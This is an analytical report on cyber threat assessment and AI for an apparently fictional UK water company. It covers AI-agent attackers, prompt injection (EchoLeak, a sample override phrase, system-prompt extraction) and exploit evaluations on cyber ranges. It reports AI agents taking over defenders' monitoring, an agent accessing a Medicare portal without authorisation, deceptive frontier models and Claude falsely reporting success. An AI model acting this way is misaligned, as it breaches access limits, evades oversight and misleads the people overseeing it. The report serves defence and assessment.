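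Claude Opus 4.6 played all five attackers on two simulated networks. One network imitated a technology company, and the other imitated a hospital provider and a government agency with strictly separated networks. Another AI agent, either Opus 4.6 or a much smaller model, defended each network and had 30 minutes to prepare. Each of the 20 combinations of attacker, network and defender had one run, which lasted about six hours.

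The attackers broke into the company network in all ten runs, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. On the separated network, the defence held or the two sides reached a stalemate in all ten. Changing the attacker's identity or the defender's model never changed which side came out ahead, although the smaller defender model lost an average of 9.8 machines on the company network, compared with 4.6 for Opus.

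Analysts often identify a group by its habits, so the researchers also checked how well each imitation matched the original. On the company network, between 55% and 80% of the techniques an agent used appeared in its group's ATT&CK profile. For APT29, 33 of 41 did. However, all five agents opened with the same techniques. In eight of the ten company runs, the attacker also took over the defender's monitoring software, a step that none of the five profiles mentions.

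The results of Balassone and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the entry barrier to operating like a state group "collapses", so that individuals can now do it. No novice took part. Specialists built the attacking system, and most of the team works for a company that develops such tools. The agents also lacked much of what makes real state groups hard to catch, such as custom malware, encrypted control channels and efforts to destroy evidence. And a match of 55 to 80% is less impressive if many of the same techniques also appear in other groups' profiles.

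The researchers' explanation for the outcome, network layout, is plausible, but preset passwords may also have contributed. The company network's security tools came with them, and the researchers call changing them the most effective thing any defender did. Because the two networks differ in several ways, it is hard to say how much of the result was due to layout alone. In earlier work on the same networks, an AI attacker facing no defender did capture the separated network, though it took about 48 hours in total, compared with four hours for the company network.

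For Marlbeck's regulator, the experiment suggests that what a company has built can matter more than who attacks it, at least when the attackers use the same model. It also weakens the evidence behind any threat assumption that names groups. If investigators find traces of a Russian group in a water company's network, a criminal who copied the group's public profile may have left them. If the investigators mistake the criminal for the group, the next profile will be wrong about who attacks water companies.

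### Help for novices and experts, and attacks without direction

AI can change the threat from attackers in ways that call for different responses. It may enable a novice to do something new, help an expert do more of what they could already do, or carry out an attack with nobody directing it.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a novice in Britain who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 but seemed unable to write its core parts without the company's model, Claude. Help of this kind mostly increases the number of people who can attempt attacks that Marlbeck should already be able to stop. The extra attempts make little difference unless Marlbeck's defences sometimes fail. If they fail once in a thousand attempts, an increase from ten attempts a year to a thousand would raise the average rate of successful attacks from one a century to one a year.

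AI lets expert attackers work faster and attack more targets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. Skilled operators could spot such mistakes, but a novice might not. Marlbeck can therefore no longer rely on being too unimportant to attack. A group with staff for three careful intrusions a year would probably choose other targets, but a group that can run 30 at once may include a regional water company.

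Google's threat researchers have also reported the first documented zero-day exploit developed with AI, and at least five malware families that use a language model to write or disguise code during an attack, according to Balassone and colleagues. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) reports that the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said in June 2026 that they had seen AI make intrusions more efficient.

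These cases are a biased sample. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude on its service, but no developer can watch someone run a downloaded model on their own computer. Attackers who avoid detection don't appear in anybody's report. Attackers therefore probably use AI more than the documented cases suggest, though we can't tell from these cases how much more.

None of these is a clear case of a hostile attack without human direction. People chose the targets in the Chinese campaign and approved the important steps. In the imitation experiment, the agents worked alone for hours, but researchers had given them a target, an objective and a place to start. Attacks are better described by who picks the target, who decides each step and who can stop them. As agents take over the decisions about each step, attackers no longer need staff awake to continue an intrusion. An agent can keep trying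 Marlbeck's gateway through a bank holiday weekend, when the company has one engineer on call.

### What still divides attackers

A good argument for still basing threat assumptions on attackers' identity is that, even if they all had the same AI model, they would differ in their goals, access, equipment and fear of being caught.

The strongest part of the reply is about intent. The UK and the EU blamed Russia's FSB security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had succeeded. A criminal gang gains little from a blackout unless somebody pays to end it. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, which reports a June 2026 speech by Horne, indicates how much intent matters. If states account for three-quarters of attacks on infrastructure, a water company has more reason to worry about state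 attackers than an online shop does.

Attackers also still differ in access, since a model can't give a gang an insider at Marlbeck. According to the guest commentary for RUSI, once both sides have similar tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still do better than AI, such as niche skills, insider work and operations that affect physical machinery. For example, an attacker who wants to damage Marlbeck's pumps needs to know how they behave as well as how to get into the network.

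States also have an advantage in infrastructure and in avoiding arrest. A state can maintain hundreds of servers for years and shelter its hackers, while a criminal in a country that cooperates with British police faces a greater risk of arrest. But that risk depends on whether investigators can identify the culprit. If AI agents can copy another group's habits, the risk falls for attackers whom investigators would have identified by their methods alone. Investigators could still use other evidence, such as payments, informants and intercepted messages.

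The reply is right about who will try, but weaker on what they can do, and even the same intentions can lead to different actions when costs change. Suppose a gang thinks it has a 2% chance of getting a £500,000 ransom from Marlbeck, so that an attempt is worth £10,000 on average. If breaking in takes £50,000 of specialists' time, the gang will leave Marlbeck alone. If a model reduces the cost to £5,000, the gang will attack, even though its motives haven't changed.

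So an attacker's identity is still useful for estimating how likely an attack is, which regulators need to know when deciding how much security to demand. To judge whether Marlbeck's defences would hold, the assessor needs to know what the attacker can do. Using a single phrase such as "organised criminals" for both purposes was acceptable while identity and capability changed together.

NCSC thinks defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and decide what counts as normal behaviour. Martin also cites NCSC's warning that the advantage "is not a given". The imitation experiment fits that view, since the defenders with separated networks did better than a capable attacker they had not identified.

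### An actor without a motive

Considering intent does not help set a target level when the threat is an AI agent that nobody has told to attack. On 4 August 2026, NCSC responded to incidents in which frontier models under evaluation had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said some had shown "human-like deceptive behaviour", according to UK Defence Journal. He called for real-time oversight and said detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough. The statement did not name individual cases.

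In one public case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

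The delay exposes a gap in incident-reporting rules. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give an organisation 24 hours to report an incident, starting when it became aware of it. If the intruder is another company's AI agent and the victim doesn't notice it, the 24 hours would not start unless the developer told somebody.

An assessor has to decide where such an agent belongs in a threat assumption. Treating it as an insider works well for Marlbeck's maintenance agent, which had a valid login. Companies already limit what trusted staff can do, require a second person for dangerous actions and keep records that staff cannot alter. These controls would also restrain an agent. But companies also rely on vetting, loyalty and the fear of dismissal, which have no obvious equivalent for software. A fault in a widely used model could also appear in many companies on the same day, whereas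 one employee's lapse would not spread to other employees. The insider category also doesn't fit the Australian case, where the agent was an outsider to Medicare.

Calling harm caused by an AI agent an accident fits the lack of hostile intent, and engineers at a water company know how to deal with accidents. They fit interlocks that make dangerous actions impossible, record near misses, and look for causes before assigning blame. But unlike a burst pipe, an agent that is blocked may try one route after another until something works. If it also conceals what it has done, the usual investigation could start from false records. An assessor who assumes that failures happen at random will underestimate how often the agent finds the one remaining gap in the safeguards.

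The case for adding a new category to a threat assumption is that neither existing category covers an actor with an attacker's skill but no hostile purpose. British ministers have taken a step in this direction by including loss of control in their plans for the Bill. A separate category would also require assessors to ask about agents, which they might otherwise forget to do. The case against is that a new category would have no tested indicators and little data, and it may encourage companies to set up a separate programme for risks that their existing controls already address.

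Testing defences doesn't seem to require a new category. Medicare's portal had to withstand what the agent did, whatever the reason, so its owners should treat another company's agent as they would any intruder. Marlbeck should restrict its own agents as it restricts insiders, and investigate their failures as accidents. An agent's lack of motive matters more when analysts estimate likelihood. They can study what Russia wants, but for agents they need to know how often incidents happen and under what conditions, so a developer's three months of silence makes their estimates worse.

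### A threat assumption without names

In an invented example, Marlbeck's assessors assumed in March that the attacker was "a criminal gang that can use published flaws but cannot find new ones". By June, the same gang could use AI to find new flaws, so the description was wrong. A description would stay accurate for longer if it stated what the attacker can do, where the attacker starts and how much the attacker will spend.

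| Element | Assumption for Marlbeck |
|---|---|
| Capability | Can build a working attack on a newly published flaw within 12 hours. Can find one unpublished flaw in the gateway. Can continue an intrusion day and night without a person at the keyboard. Cannot work out how to damage the pumps without internal plans or an engineer's help. |
| Access | Starts from the open internet, with one employee's password, or with the permissions of one software agent connected to Marlbeck's systems. Can use any model that is on general sale or free to download. Cannot enter Marlbeck's sites. |
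| Cost | Will spend up to £20,000 and 50 hours of a model's running time on Marlbeck alone. |

A gang, a state making a routine effort and a runaway AI agent could all fit this description, so the assessor doesn't have to predict which one will attack. Each line of the description also gives the assessor something to test. The unpublished flaw means that Marlbeck can't rely on patching alone, so the assessor must ask whether the water would keep flowing after an attacker took over the gateway. For the stolen password, the assessor turns to the rules on authentication. Fifty hours is a harder requirement than a six-hour exercise, and it is close to the 48 hours that the separated network lasted against an AI attacker with no defender present.

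Without the cost line, an assessor could always imagine a stronger attacker, and every regulator would end up demanding green for everything. The line should reflect who the likely attackers are and what they want. The regulator can set a low figure for a small company that offers little ransom and no strategic value, and a much higher one for a company whose failure would help a hostile state in a crisis. The figure may stay the same for years while the ability it buys increases.

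One disadvantage of this version is that board members can picture a criminal gang more easily than 50 hours of running time. The report might give a gang as an example but make clear that the gang is not the test. The numbers also look more exact than they are, because nobody can directly observe what an unknown attacker can do. The limits marked "cannot" are especially risky because a new model may remove them. The limit on damaging the pumps is the most doubtful, since a model can read equipment manuals as well as code. But a regulator can check and correct a wrong number more easily than notice a change in what people mean by "moderate capability".

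People at Marlbeck will argue most about the access line. To fill it in, somebody has to list every agent connected to the company's systems, including those that suppliers run, and say what each is allowed to do.

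## System boundaries: what is in scope when another company supplies the model

Once Marlbeck has a list of the agents connected to its systems, its assessors have to decide how much of each one to examine. The assistant that drafts work orders from contractors' reports is a difficult case because Marlbeck buys it from a software supplier, which sends every request to a model on the developer's servers. Marlbeck therefore depends on a developer that it has no contract with and that may not know Marlbeck uses its model.

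### How GovAssure draws a boundary

GovAssure has a written procedure for deciding what an assessment covers. According to Government Security Group's *GovAssure guidance*, the scheme is for government organisations, so Marlbeck doesn't have to follow it, but a water company can borrow the method. A department fills in Government Digital Service's *Scoping document* (2025), a form that starts with the organisation's purpose and ends with the choice of a CAF profile:

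1. The department describes its mission, its likely attackers and how much cyber risk it will accept.
2. It lists its essential services.
3. It lists the critical systems that support each service and picks a practical number to assess that year.
4. For each system it has picked, it records the owner, components, users and dependencies, and the route that data takes in and out. It then draws the boundary and marks the entry and exit points.
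5. It chooses the Baseline or Enhanced profile for the system and explains why.

The department's head of information security has to challenge the choices before signing the form. A government cyber adviser or the lead department then approves it.

An earlier edition of the Government Security Group's *Stage 2* guidance required departments to state exactly what they were leaving out of scope and why. They also had to consider how the omission affected other critical systems that shared the same functions. The February 2026 edition lacks that passage, but the Government Cyber Unit's *Stage 4* guidance still requires reviewers to mention every excluded component in their report and give the reason.

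A written reason for leaving a system out of scope can still be a poor one. Government Security Group's *GovAssure* (2024) is a completed form for a fictional department that sends emergency alerts about robots. The department includes its alerting software but leaves out the gateway that delivers the alerts and the web server that the software depends on. It calls them external systems, although it manages both itself. An assessor could rate everything in scope highly, but no alerts would go out if an attacker had disabled the gateway.

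The current edition of Government Security Group's *Stage 2* warns that a narrow boundary may leave out critical dependencies, while a wide one may overlap with other systems. Anything outside the organisation's control "cannot be in scope". Cloud providers' sites are also out of scope, though departments should document them.

The rule on control is awkward for AI because the customer seldom controls the model, but it has not kept AI products out of the scheme. In February 2026, Homes England (2026), the government's housing agency, announced a £200,000 contract for an independent review of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office documents and email. The agency treats Copilot as a critical system and will assess it against the Baseline profile. Under the rule on control, the review would presumably cover Copilot's settings, the documents it can reach and how staff use it, but not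 the model or Microsoft's data centres.

### Shared services and suppliers were already difficult

Marlbeck's assistant uses the same staff directory as the email system and the control room. If assessors put the directory inside the assistant's boundary, they have to examine it again for every other system that uses it. A companion page to Government Security Group's *Stage 2* tells departments that a large boundary can end up including the entire operating environment. But if every assessor leaves the directory out, it may never be assessed.

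Like NIST, the US scheme GovRAMP, which authorises cloud services for state and local government, excludes connected systems that have their own authorisation. But it also excludes those that lack one, so a boundary diagram can show both kinds as out of scope even though only the authorised systems have been assessed. The diagram is more useful if it names who assessed each excluded system or notes that nobody has.

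An organisation and its model supplier can also misunderstand who does what. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warns cloud customers that gaps open when they and their provider each assume the other is covering a task. A contract may limit how much technical detail a provider can share, so Government Security Group advises departments to involve their commercial staff early.

### What lies on each side of Marlbeck's line

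Marlbeck first has to decide whether its assistant is a critical system. Most of Government Security Group's questions for ranking systems are about loss, such as what would happen if the system stopped working and what the downtime would cost. The assistant ranks low on these because engineers could immediately go back to writing work orders by hand. But if someone manipulated the assistant while it was still working, it could send a crew to shut the wrong valve. An assessor who also asks what the assistant could do wrong while it seems to be running normally will include it among the critical systems.

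The table divides the assistant into parts. System instructions are the standing text that defines the model's job. Tool permissions determine which other software the model can use.

| Part | Side | Who can see it | Who can change it | Evidence Marlbeck can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer's staff | Developer | An outside auditor's report, if the developer shares one |
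| Hosting | Developer | Developer and its cloud provider | Developer and its cloud provider | An independent assessment, including the remaining risks |
| Safeguards | Developer | Developer; customers see only the effects | Developer | Published test results; Marlbeck's own test requests |
| System instructions | Supplier | Supplier; Marlbeck if the contract allows | Supplier | A dated copy of each version |
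| Retrieved documents | Marlbeck | Marlbeck, the documents' writers, and any company that processes the requests | Marlbeck's staff and every contractor who files a report | A list of sources and of who can write to each |
| Tool permissions | Marlbeck | Marlbeck and the supplier | Marlbeck's administrators | Account settings; a trial of a forbidden action |
| Logs | All three companies | Each company sees its own | Each company controls its own | Records from all three for one work order |

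Marlbeck can see and change the tool permissions, which limit the harm a misled assistant can do, but it cannot see inside the model or its safeguards, which affect how easily someone can mislead the assistant. Marlbeck's assessors can therefore say much more about how bad an accident could be than about how likely one is.

The supplier may regard its system instructions as confidential, but a determined user can sometimes extract them. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's cyber security agency (NCSC-IE), describes how a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. Marlbeck therefore shouldn't allow a password or a secret rule in the system instructions.

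No single company has all the logs. Marlbeck's work-order system records that the assistant created an order at 10:14. The supplier has the text sent to the model, and the developer may have a record of the request. After an accident, investigators would need to match these three records, some of which may no longer exist.

The evidence also varies in quality. *Implementing the Cloud Security Principles*, older UK government guidance, describes a provider that only asserts it is secure, which leaves the customer dependent on the provider's honesty, accuracy and completeness. Under the CAF's outcome on assurance (A2.c), NCSC lists taking vendor claims "at face value" as a red indicator. If Marlbeck knows about the safeguards only from the developer's website and believes those claims without checking them, the rating should be "not achieved". Marlbeck could improve its evidence without the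 developer's help by giving the assistant test reports that contain harmless hidden instructions and counting how often it follows them.

### Three places to put the boundary

An assessor could draw the boundary around the developer, so that a single examination of its servers, staff and safeguards would be useful to every customer. This boundary would include the model's weights, whose protection RAND's security levels were designed to grade, and the assessor could test the safeguards more thoroughly than a customer such as a water company can. Australia has a comparable arrangement for cloud services, in which assessors examine a provider so that customers can decide whether to trust it with their data. But the Australian Signals Directorate (2020) concedes that cloud computing changes fast and "resists traditional point-in-time assessments".

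The model's developer does not know what its customers have connected to the model. In one of NCSC-IE's invented scenarios, a tax authority builds agents by combining a hosted OpenAI model with open-source software that turns the model's answers into actions. A criminal breaks into the open-source software, and the agents issue fraudulent refunds and switch off the warnings. The attack would have worked even if the developer had passed a perfect assessment.

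A boundary around Marlbeck's deployment would include the tool permissions, the documents and the engineer who approves each order. Marlbeck can fix anything an assessor finds there, and the boundary fits GovAssure's rule on control. Its weakness is that it leaves out the model. If the developer relaxes a safeguard, or replaces the model without telling anyone, nothing inside the boundary changes and the rating stays the same.

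The widest boundary includes the whole supply chain and gives each company its own duties. The CAF allows for this through its supply chain outcome (A4.a), which measures how well Marlbeck manages its suppliers. Marlbeck controls how it manages them even when it does not control their computers.

Under A4.a, the rating is red if suppliers subcontract part of the work and the operator has "little or no visibility" of the subcontractors. The model's developer is a subcontractor here, so Marlbeck needs to find out which model its supplier uses and where it runs. For amber, Marlbeck must know the extent of the supply chain, put suitable security obligations into the relevant contracts and plan for incidents that start with a supplier. Green is the only rating for which NCSC requires contracts to define which duties belong to the customer and which to the supplier. It also includes mutual support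 during incidents, where appropriate. A regulator that sets the target at amber could therefore accept a contract that has suitable security obligations but doesn't define who must act when the assistant goes wrong.

For Marlbeck, a usable contract would specify who keeps the prompts and replies, and for how long. It would also name the person who can disconnect the assistant at any hour, and require the supplier to pass on any warning it gets from the developer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber supply chain risk management* recommends that the customer and supplier create and share such a division of responsibilities.

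The main objection is that Marlbeck has almost no bargaining power. A developer with millions of customers will offer a regional water company its standard terms, and the supplier between them cannot promise what the developer has refused. Water companies could negotiate together, or their regulator could publish minimum terms, but neither would guarantee that the developer would agree. Even if the contract did include the duties, that would not prove that anyone carries them out.

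It seems best to rate the deployment, because the assessor can test it, and to use A4.a for everything beyond it. The form would list each outside part with a named owner and the available evidence. Where there is no good evidence for a safeguard, the assessor should assume it will fail and ask whether the tool permissions alone would contain the damage. This is stricter than trusting the developer and may rate some good products too harshly, but it gives Marlbeck a reason to press for evidence and a way to proceed without it.

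### Prompt injection: instructions from outside the line

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions in text that it should only process. An attacker can inject the text directly, by typing it into the system, or indirectly, by planting it in something the system will read later, for example as a hidden line in a contractor's report.

David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the weakness comes from the way language models work. Marlbeck's software joins its own instruction ("draft a work order from this report") to the contractor's report and sends the model both as one piece of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word, and nothing in that process enforces a difference between instructions and content.

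NCSC-IE describes a real flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, which became known in 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that Homes England is putting through GovAssure. An attacker could email the victim a message containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that message when the victim later asked it a question, it would send private information from earlier chats to the attacker's server, without the victim clicking on anything.

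An attack like this crosses the system boundary using only permitted access. The contractor's report arrives by an approved route and contains no malicious program, and the assistant uses its own valid login. A department records on the GovAssure form where its data comes from, but for an AI system it also needs to record who could have written that data. Marlbeck's folder of contractors' reports looks like an internal source on a diagram, but dozens of outsiders can add text to it.

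Filters give limited protection. A program can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. Marking outside text as data makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. David C, a technical director at NCSC, compares the model to a "confused deputy", a trusted program tricked into using its privileges for an attacker. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable. Programmers should therefore expect a successful injection to be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools.

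He recommends that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A contractor may propose work to Marlbeck, so the assistant can draft an order from the contractor's report. Until it has finished with the report, though, it must not be able to read the map of the pipe network or send messages from Marlbeck's account, because the contractor isn't allowed to do either. Ordinary software has to enforce this, because an instruction to the model would be open to the same attack.

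The engineer's approval is a second barrier, but a weak one if the engineer sees only the assistant's summary, which the hidden text may also have shaped. Showing the original report beside the draft would help, though someone who approves 60 orders a day will not read every report closely. Logs can also help, because attackers usually need several tries, and a run of failed attempts to use a tool may reveal an attack before it works. If Marlbeck cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C's advice is that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

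### Downloadable models

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. If Marlbeck ran its assistant on such a model, the weights, hosting and safeguards would all fall inside its own system boundary. Marlbeck would benefit because the contractors' reports would stay on its own machines, it could keep every log, and the model would change only when Marlbeck replaced it.

But no supplier would enforce the safeguards. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, close an account or repair a fault for every customer at once. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this for copies people have already made. Anyone with a copy can train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. If researchers find a dangerous fault, the developer can release a better version, but Marlbeck has to notice and install it.

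Little in the CAF fits this case. Under the outcome on secure software (A4.b), an operator that uses open-source software should take "appropriate and proportionate steps" to gain enough confidence in its security. This indicator appears in the amber column but not the green one. Another amber indicator is that suitable support and maintenance arrangements exist, but a downloaded model may come with none.

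For the top rating, the operator must be able to vouch for the software's authenticity and integrity. Marlbeck can check that its copy matches the file the developer published. This would detect tampering after release, but not hidden behaviour introduced during training. Reviewers cannot read a model's weights for such behaviour the way they can search source code for unwanted functions, because the weights are billions of numbers.

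Marlbeck could also pay a third company to run the downloaded model. This supplier could keep logs, restrict access and apply its own safeguards, but it did not train the model and may know little more than Marlbeck about what went into it. An assessor should ask which company would investigate if the model behaved strangely. If none would, the supplier is doing only part of what the developer of a hosted model does.

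### One model behind many services

According to Government Security Group's *GovAssure*, departments complete a separate self-assessment for each critical system. This works when systems fail independently. If many systems use the same model, the combined result can be misleading even if every assessment is correct.

Suppose 12 water companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing their AI assistant for a day. If the failures are independent, there will be one about every eight years, nearly always affecting one company at a time, and neighbours can lend it engineers. If all 12 assistants use the same model and fail only when it does, all 12 companies will lose their assistants on the same day about once a century. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and so is the 1% in each company's assessment. But in the second case, every company's fallback plan may depend on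 the same few spare engineers.

An attack on one supplier can disrupt several organisations that depend on it. In June 2024, criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, a pathology company that served several National Health Service hospital trusts. *Guidance for organisations to build supply chain resilience against ransomware* reports that the attack affected 10,152 acute outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures at the two worst-hit trusts over four months. That account does not involve AI, but NCSC-IE describes a similar danger for AI, in which one compromised data provider disrupts several public services at once.

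A shared model also adds a kind of failure that a shared laboratory does not. A hidden instruction that works on Marlbeck's assistant may work on every assistant with the same model and similar permissions. An attacker could perfect the instruction on a purchased copy, then send it to all 12 companies in one morning.

Marlbeck cannot assess by itself the risk that several organisations will lose the same model at once. Under the CAF, assessing systems "in isolation" from their dependencies is a red indicator for risk management, but Marlbeck can record its own dependence on a model without knowing that the local hospital shares it. Two companies may not realise that their assistants, bought from different suppliers, send requests to the same developer. Someone who can see the dependencies of many organisations has to compare them. One aim of GovAssure is to give central government a strategic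 view of resilience, and its form already has a space for key dependencies. If departments named the model and its developer there, officials could count how many essential services would lose the same model together. Regulators could collect the same information from water companies.

It is less clear what they should do about a high count. Spreading services across several models would limit the effect of an outage, but not necessarily of prompt injection, because all current language models are vulnerable to it. It could also push some operators towards developers with weaker security. And when thousands of customers share a model, one repair protects them all. For an essential service, it is probably more useful to test whether staff can work without the assistant when every neighbouring company has to do the same.

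### An operator that uses no AI

If Marlbeck removes the assistant, the leak-prediction model and the maintenance agent, its boundary diagram no longer contains a model, and nobody has to ask a developer for evidence.

Marlbeck's assessors should check that this is true. In NCSC-IE's survey of Irish public bodies, respondents said ungoverned use of AI tools was a current concern. An engineer at Marlbeck might paste a fault report into a public chatbot for a quicker answer. The supplier of the remote-access gateway may also use AI to write its software, which Marlbeck would discover only by asking.

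The boundary determines which systems the assessors examine, but attackers can use AI even if the company and its suppliers do not. On the GovAssure form, an organisation describes its likely attackers before it lists its systems, so the attackers' use of AI belongs in the assessment wherever the boundary is drawn. The CAF requires the same through its outcome on understanding threats (A2.b), where even the amber rating depends on an up-to-date understanding of common attack methods.

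Giving up AI therefore removes some ways into Marlbeck's systems, but a gang can still use a model to search the gateway for flaws. The assessor still needs to know how well the available models find such flaws, even though Marlbeck is no longer a customer of any company that makes them.

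## Exploit capability: how it is measured at each release

Marlbeck cannot itself measure how well the available models find flaws, because nobody on its staff tests models and it has no spare network to test them on. Its assessors depend on results that governments, developers and security companies publish when a new model comes out. Two such results can look contradictory and both be right, because the testers may have measured different abilities or given the model different amounts of help.

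### What counts as exploit capability

Exploit capability is a model's ability to find software flaws and turn them into working attacks, alone or with a person's help. A model would have this capability if it found the programming error in Marlbeck's gateway and wrote a program that got in without a password. Some models can spot a likely error but can't write an attack that exploits it.

Security knowledge is a weaker ability than exploit capability. A model can explain why certain errors let intruders past a login page and still fail to find such an error in the gateway's software.

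Completing an attack takes more than exploit capability. An attacker who gets through the gateway still has to work out what else is on the network, reach the control room and stop the pumps, and has to recover whenever a step fails. OpenAI distinguished between the two abilities when it released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The model could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but it could not by itself carry out a whole attack on a hardened target, meaning one whose owners have closed off the usual weaknesses. OpenAI's definition of "Critical", its highest risk rating, also has a separate test for each ability.

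To measure how much a model helps a person, testers would have to give the same task to people with and without the model and compare how far they got. Testers mostly run the model alone. This can underestimate what an expert could do with the model, because the expert might steer it out of a dead end that would have ended a test run. It can also overestimate what a novice could do, because the novice might never get the model to the starting point that the testers arranged.

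The consultancy Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index scores a model's vulnerability research separately from its execution of attacks. It bases the scores on network traffic and machine logs rather than the model's own reports, a sensible precaution given Claude's false reports during the Chinese campaign of 2025.

### From exam questions to real software

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | What a good score leaves open |
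|---|---|---|
| Question set | Answer multiple-choice questions about security | Whether it can do any of what it describes |
| Isolated challenge | Solve one puzzle, often from a hacking competition | Whether it can join many steps together |
| Exploit-writing benchmark | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | Whether it could have found the flaw |
| Cyber range | Attack a simulated network until it reaches a set goal | Whether real networks are like the simulated one |
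| Trial on real software | Break into products that people actually use | Whether doing so would get an attacker any further |

The order is roughly chronological and also runs from least to most realistic. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, writes in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that researchers began with multiple-choice questions and then borrowed challenges from hacking competitions, which were harder but often unrealistic.

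The best models can now solve most of the competition challenges too. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that no model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. But each challenge tests one skill, and a real intrusion may take dozens of steps across many machines.

The tests in the last two rows are realistic in different ways. An exercise on a cyber range can be as long as a real attack, but the network is invented. Trials on real software have a genuine target, though it is often a single product with no network around it. A regulator who wants to know whether an attacker could get from Marlbeck's gateway to its pumps needs both kinds of evidence.

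### The Last Ones

AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in which the attacker tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The designers deliberately built in the attack route, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. A model that fails to finish still gets credit for how far it got. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route.

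In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, according to The Decoder.

An attacker who can retry doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This calculation assumes that the attacker loses only money when an attempt fails. If a defender notices the first attempt and closes the way in, the second may be much less likely to succeed.

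In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is the more relevant range for a water company like Marlbeck, whose pumps run on the same general kind of equipment, though a seven-step exercise is much simpler than a pumping station.

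### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges with NCSC's advice. On 1 December it published results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that NCSC reviewed the design. The designers spent five months working through how attackers might approach the network and following many standard defensive practices.

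The testers did not deliberately build a way into Zero Energy, so they could not be sure that a solution existed, as they could with The Last Ones, where they had put one in themselves. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can discover and use an attack path by itself.

| Model (all from OpenAI) | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost of model usage |
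|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an unrelated fault in the testing equipment. The headline figures, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months some coverage compared with this run were spent building the range, not completing it. AISI has not published a human team's time for Zero Energy, so there is no equivalent of the 20 hours for The Last Ones.

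Besides applying known methods, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is a problem for an assessor who relies on a list of known techniques.

The test had four important limits:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. The results therefore describe what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, which is some way from what a criminal with an ordinary account could get out of it.
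- Automated security controls were running, but no security team watched the network or responded. The runs tell us nothing about whether the model could have avoided detection or kept its access once someone started looking.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.
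- The network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. Thesis9 notes that this works both ways, since the model had fewer ways in but also less to search.

The foothold is the strongest reason to doubt the headline claim that the model "broke into" a company. The result provides little evidence about whether GPT-6.2 Astra could get through Marlbeck's gateway from the internet, but much more about what would happen afterwards. Marlbeck's threat assumption already includes attackers who start with an employee's password or a software agent's permissions. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

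The effect of the missing security team is harder to judge. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, long enough for an alert team to notice something, but Marlbeck has such a team only on weekdays.

### What 12 successes in 12 runs can support

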